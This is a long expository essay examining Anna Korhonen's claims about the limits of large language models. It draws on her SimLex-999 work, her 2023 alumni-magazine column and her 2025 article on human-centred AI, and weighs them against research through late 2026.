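# Anna Korhonen on the limits of large language models

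## Korhonen's work on word meaning and the founding of her centre, to 2022

Anna Korhonen is Professor of Natural Language Processing at the University of Cambridge. Her field is the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language, such as translators, search tools and chatbots. She studied linguistics at Helsinki and Reading, then took a master's degree in speech and language processing and a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge. *Anna Korhonen*, her member page at the European scholarly academy Academia Europaea, lists research posts at Cambridge, Pennsylvania and Tokyo between 2001 and 2005, then a Royal Society fellowship until 2014 and the Cambridge chair from 2017. The biography beside this list wrongly dates her doctorate to 1968.

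Korhonen co-directs Cambridge's Language Technology Laboratory. She has directed the university's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) since 2022, and she joined the United Nations scientific panel on AI in February 2026. Much of her research concerns practical matters, such as languages with little digital text and mining biomedical papers. Her interest in word meaning is older. She is a past president of SIGLEX, an association of researchers who use computers to study vocabulary, according to ELLIS Unit Cambridge's *Anna Korhonen*. Her University of Cambridge faculty profile, *Professor Anna Korhonen*, also lists cognitive modelling of language as an interest.

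### Public sources for her views

Korhonen has made few public statements about what language models cannot do, and some are better evidence of her own opinions than others.

- A magazine column in the first person argues against the idea that AI will outsmart people. It is opinion, in her own voice.
- An opinion article of 2025, Korhonen's *Humans should be at the heart of AI*, makes the case for building AI on knowledge of people. She signed it, and her university published it on its own website.
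- Short statements accompany announcements, such as the one for the launch of her centre. They run to a sentence or two and speak for an institution as well as for her.
- She gave the closing keynote at EMNLP 2026, a major conference in her field. Her theme, in CHIA's one-sentence summary, was that language AI would work better for most of the world's people if developers began from what the speakers of each language need.
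- The UN panel's report has 40 authors. It is evidence of what she was willing to put her name to, and weak evidence of what she would write alone.
- Her research papers, which the ACL Anthology page *Anna Korhonen* collects, nearly all have several authors and report findings more than opinions. One from 2025, for example, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4 follows detailed linguistic instructions for paraphrasing. The model often fell back on simple changes of word or syntax.

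### Next-token prediction, understanding and grounding

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, gives the example "The cat sat on the ___". A well-trained model assigns a high probability to "mat" and a very low one to most other words.

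Training starts from a network whose numerical weights are more or less random. The training program feeds it a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. It repeats the step across an enormous body of text. For a passage of tokens w₁, w₂, … the quantity that training reduces is

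−[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …]

where each term is the model's probability for a token given the ones before it. To produce text, the program picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the string and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The quantity above depends on text alone. Neither the truth of a sentence nor the objects it describes enter into it.

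This is why researchers disagree about whether such systems understand language. Understanding here means grasping what words mean and what a speaker intends in context, rather than producing plausible text. Grounding is the connection between words and the physical and social world they describe. A child learns "hot" partly by touching things, while a model trained only on text learns the word from the words around it.

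Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, describe two views on whether language models have concepts like ours. One is that the models work with statistical associations between forms of words and lack concepts grounded in physical and social situations. Its supporters point to mistakes that people would not make, and to answers that change with small changes of context. Opponents reply that performance alone is a poor guide to underlying competence, and that nobody has settled how far concepts need grounding. On their view, meaning may arise largely from the relations among concepts, many of which are found in language, so much depends on how much of the world is recorded in text.

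### SimLex-999

Korhonen worked on a narrower version of this problem a decade earlier. With Felix Hill, then at Cambridge, and Roi Reichart of the Technion in Israel, she built a test of whether programs can tell when two words mean nearly the same thing. *SimLex-999* (2014) distinguishes similarity from association. Cup and mug are similar because they are the same sort of object and do the same job, whereas coffee and cup are associated because they often appear together, even though one is a drink or a plant and the other is a solid object made by people.

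Models that learn from co-occurrence tend to blur the distinction between words with similar meanings, such as "cup" and "mug", and words that are merely associated, such as "cup" and "coffee". The models of the time represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers derived from the words found near it in text. In the simplest kind, a program counts how often each of 2,000 common words appears within a few words of "cup", gives more weight to pairings that are more common than chance, and uses the resulting numbers as the vector for "cup". Word2vec, a well-known model from Google researchers, instead learned its vectors by predicting neighbouring words. The effect was much the same, in that words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Cup" and "mug" get similar vectors because both appear near "drink". "Coffee" appears near "drink" too, often in the same sentence as "cup",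 and every such sentence gives "coffee" and "cup" neighbours in common.

Existing tests did little to expose the problem. In the most popular, WordSim-353, raters scored word pairs for "similarity", but the top of the scale was defined as "very closely related", and coffee and cup scored 6.8 out of 10. A model that had learned how unlike the two things are would have scored lower on the test. The best models' scores also correlated with the human ratings at 0.71, above the 0.61 between pairs of raters, so the task looked nearly solved. Association is also often a fair stand-in for similarity. Across a large set of word pairs from free-association experiments, Hill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the strength of association and closeness in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations.

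#### How people rated the pairs

SimLex-999 contains 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs, ranging from concrete to highly abstract. Nine hundred of the pairs came from the free-association data, so that most pairs have some association whether or not they are similar. The other 99 are random pairings with no known association.

The team recruited 500 US residents, all self-declared native speakers of English, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The instructions explained similarity with examples instead of a formal definition, contrasting synonyms (cup and mug) and near-synonyms (alligator and crocodile) with pairs that are related but not similar (car and crash). Each participant rated 119 pairs, a few at a time, by moving a slider from 0 to 6. Participants also answered check questions along the way, in which they picked the most similar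 of three associated pairs, such as bread and butter, bread and toast, or stale and bread.

About 50 people rated each pair. The team shifted the scores of 32 raters who consistently scored high or low, and dropped 99 participants who failed a check or agreed too little with the rest. The published ratings are averages on a scale from 0 to 10. "Student" and "pupil" received 9.40, while "smart" and "dumb", which people associate strongly, received 0.60.

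#### How models were scored

A model's score takes two steps. The first is to compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors in each pair, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. Suppose a program counts how often "drink", "morning" and "clay" appear near each word it compares. With invented counts, cup has the vector (4, 2, 2), mug (2, 1, 4) and coffee (6, 4, 0). The cosine is 18 / (4.90 × 4.58), or 0.80, for cup and mug, and 32 / (4.90 × 7.21), or 0.91, for cup and coffee, so the program places cup nearer to coffee than to mug.

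The second step uses Spearman rank correlation to compare the model's ordering of the pairs with the human one. Only the order counts, so cosines and ratings can use different scales. The five pairs below continue the example, and all their ratings and cosines are invented.

| Word pair | Human rating | Model's cosine | Human rank | Model's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 9.2 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
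| road, street | 8.5 | 0.74 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| car, train | 6.1 | 0.55 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| coffee, cup | 1.8 | 0.91 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| moon, carpet | 0.3 | 0.08 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With n pairs and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 72/120, or 0.40, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. The score is below 1 only because the model misplaced coffee and cup. If it had ranked that pair fourth, the three pairs it ranked second to fourth would each have moved up a place and the score would have been 1.

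#### Scores in 2014 and since

The average correlation between two human raters on SimLex-999 was 0.67. The models that Hill and colleagues tested scored between 0.098 and 0.414, with word2vec scoring highest. Each of the neural models did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs. A variant of word2vec that learned from grammatical relations instead of plain word sequences did somewhat better.

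The 2014 version of the paper ends with the forecast that models that learn only from language "may never reach human-level performance" on tests of this kind, because much of what people know, especially about concrete things, seems to rest on perception as much as on language. This is an early statement, under Korhonen's name, of the idea that text alone leaves something out.

Later models have exceeded the forecast on SimLex-999. Trott gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions as the human raters and asked it for ratings directly, without using vectors. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.86. The old figure of 0.67 is a low bar because it compares individual raters with each other, and individual ratings are noisier than averages. The correlation between one rater and the average of all the others is 0.78, which GPT-4 also exceeded. GPT-4's training data may have included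 some of the ratings, since SimLex-999 had been public for years. Trott thought such contamination was unlikely to explain the model's results on a different dataset, which records how closely a word's form resembles its meaning.

GPT-4 is hard to use as evidence about grounding because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Xu and colleagues' work on LLaMA3-70B, a Meta model trained on text, is more relevant. They gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", had it predict the word, and took its internal vector for each concept. Similarities between those vectors correlated with the SimLex-999 ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older type of word-vector model. LLaMA3-70B matched the ratings about as well as a single human rater does. Both GPT-4 and LLaMA3 are old by the standards of late 2026.

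Later evidence supports the reasoning behind the forecast better than the forecast itself. Trott found larger errors for concrete word pairs, where missing perception ought to show, than for abstract ones. Text does carry some sensory knowledge, but unevenly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for musical pitch and 0.84 for colours, but the best model reached only 0.54 for tastes and 0.42 for timbre. SimLex-999 also presents words with no sentence or speaker, so a high score is evidence about word meaning but provides little evidence about whether a model grasps what somebody intends.

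### The founding of the centre

Cambridge founded CHIA in 2022 with Korhonen as its director. In the launch statement, she said that new technologies have historically brought both good and bad changes, and that AI would probably do the same. She said in CHIA's *People at the heart of AI* that the centre's goal was to "put humans at the centre of every stage of AI development", from basic research and applications to commercialisation and policymaking, to help ensure that AI benefits everyone. The statement is undated but may come from the formal launch on 8 February 2023, where she presented the centre's vision, according to CHIA's *Official launch event* (2023).

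Her statement describes human-centred AI, which is designed around people's needs and values, to support them and not replace them. The centre's name refers instead to human-inspired AI, whose design draws on knowledge of human cognitive, social and creative intelligence. A system could be one without the other, since a program modelled closely on human memory might serve its users badly and a very useful program might work nothing like a mind.

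CHIA's founding announcement called for AI "equipped with a better understanding of the human intelligence, values and needs", wording that Korhonen's 2025 article repeats almost exactly. The centre planned to supply that understanding by bringing engineers and mathematicians together with philosophers and social scientists, and by training graduate students across those fields. The announcement listed healthcare, education, climate science and economic sustainability as areas where AI could assist people. It was much less specific about method than SimLex-999, and did not identify which findings about human intelligence would improve which systems or how to measure the improvement.

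## The column against the idea that AI will outsmart people

Korhonen set out her views on the limits of AI for a general audience in a column, "This idea must die: 'AI will outsmart the human race'". It appeared on pages 44 and 45 of the Lent Term 2023 issue of the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Alumni Magazine*, and the web version is undated. Lent term runs from January to March. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, so the column is probably about the first version of ChatGPT.

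The magazine credits *This idea must die* to a journalist, Woodward, although the column is written in Korhonen's first person. Journalists often write columns of this kind from an interview. It is reasonable to treat the claims as Korhonen's, but less safe to draw much from the choice of a single word.

Korhonen is more cautious in the column than its headline suggests. She does not rule out that machines will one day outsmart people, remarking, "I don't like saying never!" She argues that AI was still far from human level, that the hype about it outsmarting people or taking over had no technical basis, and that it would lack what makes people unique (experience of the world, creativity, empathy, values and social skills) "for a long time to come". She is much firmer on consciousness, saying "categorically" that there is no hint of it in existing systems or on the horizon of research.

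### Whether models only repeat existing knowledge

The column concedes that ChatGPT can write poems and pass exams, but objects that "it is only repeating back knowledge that already exists". Taken literally, this was too strong even in 2023. A model picks each token from a probability distribution, and a poem it writes on request about a bus strike in Aberdeen is unlikely to appear in its training text. The claim is more plausible if it means that ChatGPT could rearrange what people had found out into new sentences, but could not find out anything new. This was roughly true of the first ChatGPT.

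It is no longer true of the best models. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Some of its zeros are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part exactly 1/2. An equivalent statement is about prime numbers. The number of primes up to x is close to a smooth function called li(x), and the hypothesis limits the error to a constant times √x log x. Nobody had proved this in more than 160 years, so there was no finished proof for Claude to repeat.

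Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge and Claude had proved was the hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check on computers at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

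#### What the mathematician contributed

Alpöge did a good deal of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from his letter describing it. He planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" problem, and he steered the work to the real setting that matched it. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

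His letter gives one example of what Claude added. The proof descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the hypothesis, which involves counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov built an auxiliary function that is zero at every one of these points, several times over. If there are N points and the function has a zero of multiplicity m at each, its total number of zeros is at least N × m. Its degree limits that total, so

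N ≤ degree / m

and a high multiplicity gives a tight bound on N. Whole numbers offer no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, because finding one would be something like differentiating a whole number. The toy problem suggested imitating it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed how long the chain should be: √X steps for a sum over primes and their powers up to X. Alpöge expected that line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

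This is the account of an Anthropic employee, but a prominent sceptic agrees with him about the human contribution. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge guided it over months. Alpöge's letter gives a shorter timeline, from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. Marcus also wrote that he had not heard of any new technique or concept in the proof, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description of the chain.

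Claude had also produced new mathematics with less direction. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic described asking it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but while trying it found a new result about the zeta function. Alpöge and a colleague then studied how the result related to earlier work, and Claude and another staff member formalised it in Lean.

Claude's proof builds on Stepanov's argument and many published theorems, so a defender of the column could say that it recombines existing ideas. Mathematicians do this too, and a recombination that settles a question nobody could answer is new knowledge by any ordinary standard. Most of the proof's value to people is still to come. In an interview for *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, gave the computer check great weight but said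 that he did not yet understand the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide for human readers ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove, for which the full arguments existed only in Lean.

Marcus's better point is that the result may not generalise, because a computer can check a proof but has no comparable way to check a medical diagnosis or a business plan. The column raises the related question of what developers would do once they had used nearly all the text on the internet. Part of their answer has been to train models on problems whose solutions a program can check, so one would expect models to go beyond existing knowledge first in mathematics. The proof refutes the general claim that AI can only repeat what people know, but it is weaker evidence about creativity in fields where answers are harder to check.

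### Experience of the physical and social world

Korhonen's second claim is that ChatGPT cannot "replicate the human experience of the social and physical world". The column gives no argument for this, but the best-known one in her field is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. The intention is about something outside language, such as a room the speaker wants someone to leave or a fact about the world. They conclude that a system that has seen only language has no way to learn the other side of the relation.

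They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give useful help because it doesn't know what the words "bear" and "stick" refer to.

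One of the replies came from Felix Hill, who had built SimLex-999 with Korhonen. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. For example, no object corresponds to the word "debt", and someone who knows how debts relate to lending, promises, interest and default knows most of what there is to know about them. Text contains a lot of information about such relations. On this view, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has captured meaning. Knowing that it was trained on text to predict the next word is not enough.

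The two papers disagree mainly about what meaning is. If meaning by definition includes a link to something outside language, a model trained only on text lacks it however well it performs. If relations between concepts are enough for much of meaning, experiments can test whether such a model has it. Xu and colleagues' results on word similarity support Piantadosi and Hill and are the sort of evidence they ask for, but the weak scores for taste and timbre count against them.

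The octopus is also a worse description of AI now than it was in 2020. Leading models train on images as well as text, and many run programs and see the results. Bender and Koller's argument covered only systems that learn from the form of language, and they accepted that other kinds of data could supply part of what was missing. Language models can also help control a robot, and one did so before the column appeared. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) connected Google's language model PaLM to a one-armed wheeled robot to make PaLM-SayCan. When someone told the robot about a spilled drink, PaLM estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step, and a separate system trained on robot data estimated how likely that skill was to work from the robot's current position. The program multiplied the two estimates and chose the skill with the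 highest score. In a mock kitchen, the robot planned a correct sequence of steps for 84% of requests and carried out 74% successfully.

PaLM had learned from text that a sponge helps with a spill, while the octopus could not give similar help with a stick. PaLM still needed the other system to determine which steps were possible in the room, which fits Bender and Koller's view that text leaves out the link to the world. The experiment also concerns what a model can do, whereas Korhonen wrote about experience. A system could walk across a room without experiencing anything. The result is therefore compatible with her claim about physical experience as she stated it, but it contradicts the practical conclusion readers would naturally draw, that language models are of no use in a physical setting. The kitchen robot has little bearing on the social half of her claim.

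### Performance outside English

Korhonen also writes in the column that the performance of ChatGPT and similar programs "falls away very rapidly when you move beyond English". This is the claim closest to her own research. Three years earlier she had co-written *XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020), a test of common sense in 11 languages, including Swahili, Tamil, Haitian Creole and a variety of Quechua spoken in Peru. Translators translated 600 questions from an existing English test. Each question describes a situation, and the test-taker chooses which of two options is the more likely cause or effect. For example, if a man has broken his toe, did he drop a hammer on his foot or get a hole in his sock? Guessing gives a score of 50%.

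Researchers at the time usually took a model trained on text in many languages, fine-tuned it on the task in English and then tested it directly in the other languages. Ponti and colleagues found that this worked less well than translating the questions into English and having a model answer them in English. The models' common sense was partly tied to English. XCOPA is now mainly of historical interest, because choosing between two short options is too easy to distinguish between strong models.

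Evidence from the time of the column supports Korhonen for some languages but not others. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) translated a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects into other languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English, 84.0% in Spanish and 62.0% in Telugu, a language with tens of millions of speakers in India. The drop depends much more on how much text exists in the language than on whether the language is English.

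The gap was still there two years later, when *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on the same set of harder exam questions in 29 languages. If the questions had differed, a low score in Swahili might only mean that the Swahili questions were harder. The models did well in languages with plenty of training text and markedly worse in those with little, and the gaps reached 24.3%.

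In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) examined 13 model variants on 11 multilingual datasets and found that higher overall performance did not imply greater fairness across languages. As an invented example, suppose one model scores 90 in English and 60 in Swahili, and another scores 70 and 66. The first has the higher average but a wider gap between languages, and the averages alone would not show that a Swahili speaker is slightly better off with the second.

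Fluency can also hide the problem. Razumovskaia, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Analyzing and Adapting Large Language Models for Few-Shot Multilingual NLU*, compared ways of getting models to perform a task in a new language from a handful of examples. Further training on text in that language could improve a model's output in it, at least on the surface. But when the researchers tested the model's understanding by putting examples in the prompt, it had not improved to match and remained limited, especially in languages with little digital text.

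Korhonen has also worked on a remedy. Models learn to follow instructions from pairs of requests and good answers, which are scarce in most languages. In *MURI*, Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025) take an existing human-written text in, say, Yoruba, and use translation and a language model to produce a request that the text would suitably answer. The answer is then natural Yoruba, even if the request is not. They built more than two million pairs in 200 languages this way.

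This claim has held up best of the column's four about capability, though "beyond English" should read "beyond the languages with the most text". The strongest models of late 2026 came out after the 2025 results and may well have narrowed the gap.

### Consciousness and empathy

Korhonen's claim about consciousness is the only one she makes without hedging, and it is the hardest to test. There is no accepted way to detect consciousness in a machine. A model's descriptions of itself are poor evidence, because it was trained on large amounts of text in which people describe their inner lives, and it would produce similar sentences whether or not it had an inner life. In 2022 Google engineer Blake Lemoine took such statements from the company's LaMDA model as a sign of sentience, but few researchers agreed with him.

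Another approach is to look at how systems work. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) listed 14 properties that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, then assessed which of them existing AI systems had. One theory, for example, holds that a mind is conscious when specialised processes share information through a central "workspace" of limited capacity. The method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers dispute. Butlin and colleagues concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties.

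The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar view in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023). He put the chance that the models of the day were conscious below 10%, but thought there was a serious possibility that their successors would be within a decade. Both works support Korhonen about the ChatGPT of 2023, but they count against her claim that there was nothing "on the horizon" either, and against her use of "categorically". There is no agreed test for consciousness, so such confidence is hard to justify in either direction.

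Whether AI can empathise depends on what "empathise" means. If it means feeling something in response to another person's feelings, a system that feels nothing cannot do it, so the question depends on whether AI is conscious. But people also call a letter or a reply empathetic when it recognises what someone is going through and responds with care, which readers can judge from the text alone.

Models do well in the second sense. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of good and bad personal experiences, along with replies from an AI system and from people, and rated how compassionate each reply was. They rated the AI's replies higher on average, even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line responders and when participants knew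 which replies came from AI. However, the participants were judging single written replies to somebody else's situation, and the experiments did not measure whether a person in distress is better off after weeks of talking to an AI system.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave more than 6,000 participants AI-written replies about their own emotional situations, and told some of them that a person had written the reply. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than did participants who knew that AI had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People seem to want the feeling as well as the words, and Korhonen said ChatGPT lacked that feeling.

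## The 2025 case for building AI on knowledge of people

Two years after her column on what AI lacks, Korhonen wrote about how people should build it. The article, *Humans should be at the heart of AI* (3 April 2025), is a few hundred words long and more hopeful than the column. She thinks AI could advance climate science, improve healthcare and education, and help public services get resources to the people who need them.

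Korhonen writes that current AI systems "lack the flexibility and contextual understanding of human intelligence". She says they struggle with the nuances of human behaviour and social dynamics, and are limited in communication, reasoning and judgment, so they fall short of supporting people in many critical tasks. She names no system or task, which makes these claims harder to check than the ones in the column.

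### Her four remedies

- **Human-centred design.** Developers should build AI to work with people and extend their abilities, rather than to replace them. It should reflect their values and serve diverse communities, "not just a privileged few".
- **Research across disciplines.** Computer scientists should work with social, behavioural, cognitive, clinical and environmental scientists, and with people in the arts. Korhonen thinks universities are well placed to lead this.
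- **Testing in real settings.** Researchers should work with companies, policymakers, charities and civil society to find out what people need, then try the technology where they would use it.
- **Broader education.** People who build AI should also learn about the social, ethical, environmental and industrial setting of their work. Her example is Cambridge's MPhil and PhD programmes in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, which began in October 2025.

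Korhonen has an interest in the matter, since universities, and her own centre in particular, would gain from the change she recommends. That is no reason to reject the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI could do a great deal of good.
2. It will not do so while it supports people poorly in critical tasks.
3. It supports them poorly because it is inflexible, misses context and is limited in communication, reasoning and judgment.
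4. It has these limits because its developers have drawn too little on knowledge of people.
5. The four remedies would supply that knowledge.
6. Therefore developers need to change fundamentally how they make AI.

Korhonen's case depends mostly on her claim about what causes the limits, which she asserts without arguing for it. She gives no example of a system that failed because it lacked psychology, or of one that improved because of it. Other causes could produce the same limits. A model might reason badly because it is too small or was trained on too few hard problems, and it might miss the context because nobody gave it the documents a human colleague would have read. A short opinion piece has little room for evidence, but the cause matters because it affects the remedy. If the cause is too little training, the obvious remedy is more training, and the disciplines on her list have much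 less to contribute.

### More capable or more useful

Korhonen also conflates two claims. The first is that knowledge of people makes AI more capable, so that it can solve problems it otherwise could not, which is the promise of human-inspired AI. The second is that this knowledge makes AI more useful to people, which is the aim of human-centred AI. Her centre has often made the second claim in public. The University of Cambridge's *Placing humans at the centre of Artificial Intelligence*, which announces a conversation between Korhonen and two colleagues about launching the centre, describes a responsibility to design the technology to serve "the best interests of humanity".

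The difference has practical consequences, as Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) found in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants had a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People working with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The people using models often left out details the model needed, and they did not always act on its correct suggestions.

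The models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details. The result is still good evidence for Korhonen's third remedy, because an exam would not have revealed the problem. It also supports the claim about usefulness, because the difficulty was in how people and models exchanged information. It offers little support for the claim about capability, because the models already had most of the medical knowledge.

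### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) raises a strong objection to the capability claim. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He writes that over 70 years of AI research, researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying, but then progress slows. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning, which are general methods that can use more of it, overtake the hand-built system.

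One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Another example, speech recognition, is closer to Korhonen's field. In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and newer statistical methods that did more computation beat them. Sutton concludes that minds are too complex for researchers to write their contents into a program, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

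Suppose, for illustration, that expert knowledge adds 10 points to a system's score, once, and that each doubling of computing power adds 3 points to a system without it. After four doublings, the system without expert knowledge has gained 12 points and is ahead. But if the doublings helped both systems equally, the one with expert knowledge would stay 10 points ahead. Sutton's objection therefore also depends on the claim that hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system and make it worse at using extra computing power. That was true in the cases his essay describes, but it need not be true of every way of using knowledge about people.

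#### What drove the gains of 2025 and 2026

Much of the progress of 2025 and 2026 fits Sutton's pattern. An early and unusually well-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1*, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, a few months before Korhonen's article. Its researchers took a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text and trained it further by reinforcement learning, without showing it worked examples of human reasoning. A program checked the model's answers to mathematics and coding problems and rewarded the correct ones. During this training, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps, although nobody had programmed it to.

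Leading companies publish less about their methods, but what they do publish supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and large investments in pre-training (the initial training on text and other data), reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions, where a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Astra was more efficient than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of levels. He regarded this as human-level performance on the benchmark and also saw a real improvement in how efficiently the model learns to handle unfamiliar environments.

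This is strong evidence against the idea that AI needs a new foundation in the human sciences before it can be flexible, at least in small worlds with definite goals. The claim that AI is limited in reasoning has held up even less well. Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November 2026. Korhonen's article was much more accurate about the models of April 2025, when she wrote it, but she was wrong to treat their limits as a sign that the existing approach could not go much further.

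### The best reply to Sutton

A defender of Korhonen could point out that "alignment" is on OpenAI's list, and that it relies heavily on information about what people want. An early example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI work that led to ChatGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good answers and then ranked several answers that a model had given to the same request. From the rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. For two answers A and B, training fits the scores to the formula

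P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points for A means a chance of about 88%. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers with high scores.

People preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Information from people therefore improved usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the training also made the models worse at some standard tests, including one of translation from French, until the researchers mixed in more of the original kind of training. Because a model can become more useful to people while becoming less capable, Korhonen's two claims need separate evidence.

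Sutton could answer that this was another victory for learning. The researchers collected people's preferences as data and let the model find the pattern, without needing a theory of why people prefer one answer to another. But the formula above belongs to a family of models of choice that psychologists have worked on since the 1920s. Reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, grew partly out of psychologists' experiments on how animals learn from rewards. The study of minds has therefore contributed to the general methods themselves. Most of that contribution is decades old, though, and came from a much narrower range of work than the clinical and environmental sciences and the arts that Korhonen recommends.

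The best reply is to give up on writing theories of the mind into models and instead use knowledge of people to decide what training should reward. More computing power makes a system better at reaching a target, but somebody has to choose the target. If a company trained an AI tutor to maximise the minutes that pupils spend with it, enough computing power would produce a very capable system that teaches them little. To choose a better target, the company would need to know something about learning, such as that people remember more when they practise at intervals than when they cram. This is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*. The argument supports the claim about usefulness, and it also applies to capability in tasks where the ability itself concerns people, such as teaching or explaining. It gives little reason to expect that psychology would make a model better at number theory.

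### Her own research

Many of Korhonen's research papers have aims other than showing that knowledge of people improves models. *TopViewRS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, tested whether models that take both images and text can read maps. Its dataset contains 11,384 multiple-choice questions about indoor spaces seen from above. Some maps look realistic, while others show each kind of object as a coloured area. The four tasks range from recognising objects to reasoning about a route through the rooms, so the researchers could distinguish a model that fails to recognise a sofa from one that recognises it but cannot work out what is next to it.

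The researchers tested ten models and found a gap of more than 50% between the models and the average person. In some cases the models did worse than random guessing. Asking them to reason step by step improved results by 5.82% on average. The way people read maps inspired the test, but the researchers used people only for comparison and did not build a model on findings about human navigation. The scores are for 2024 models and are now out of date.

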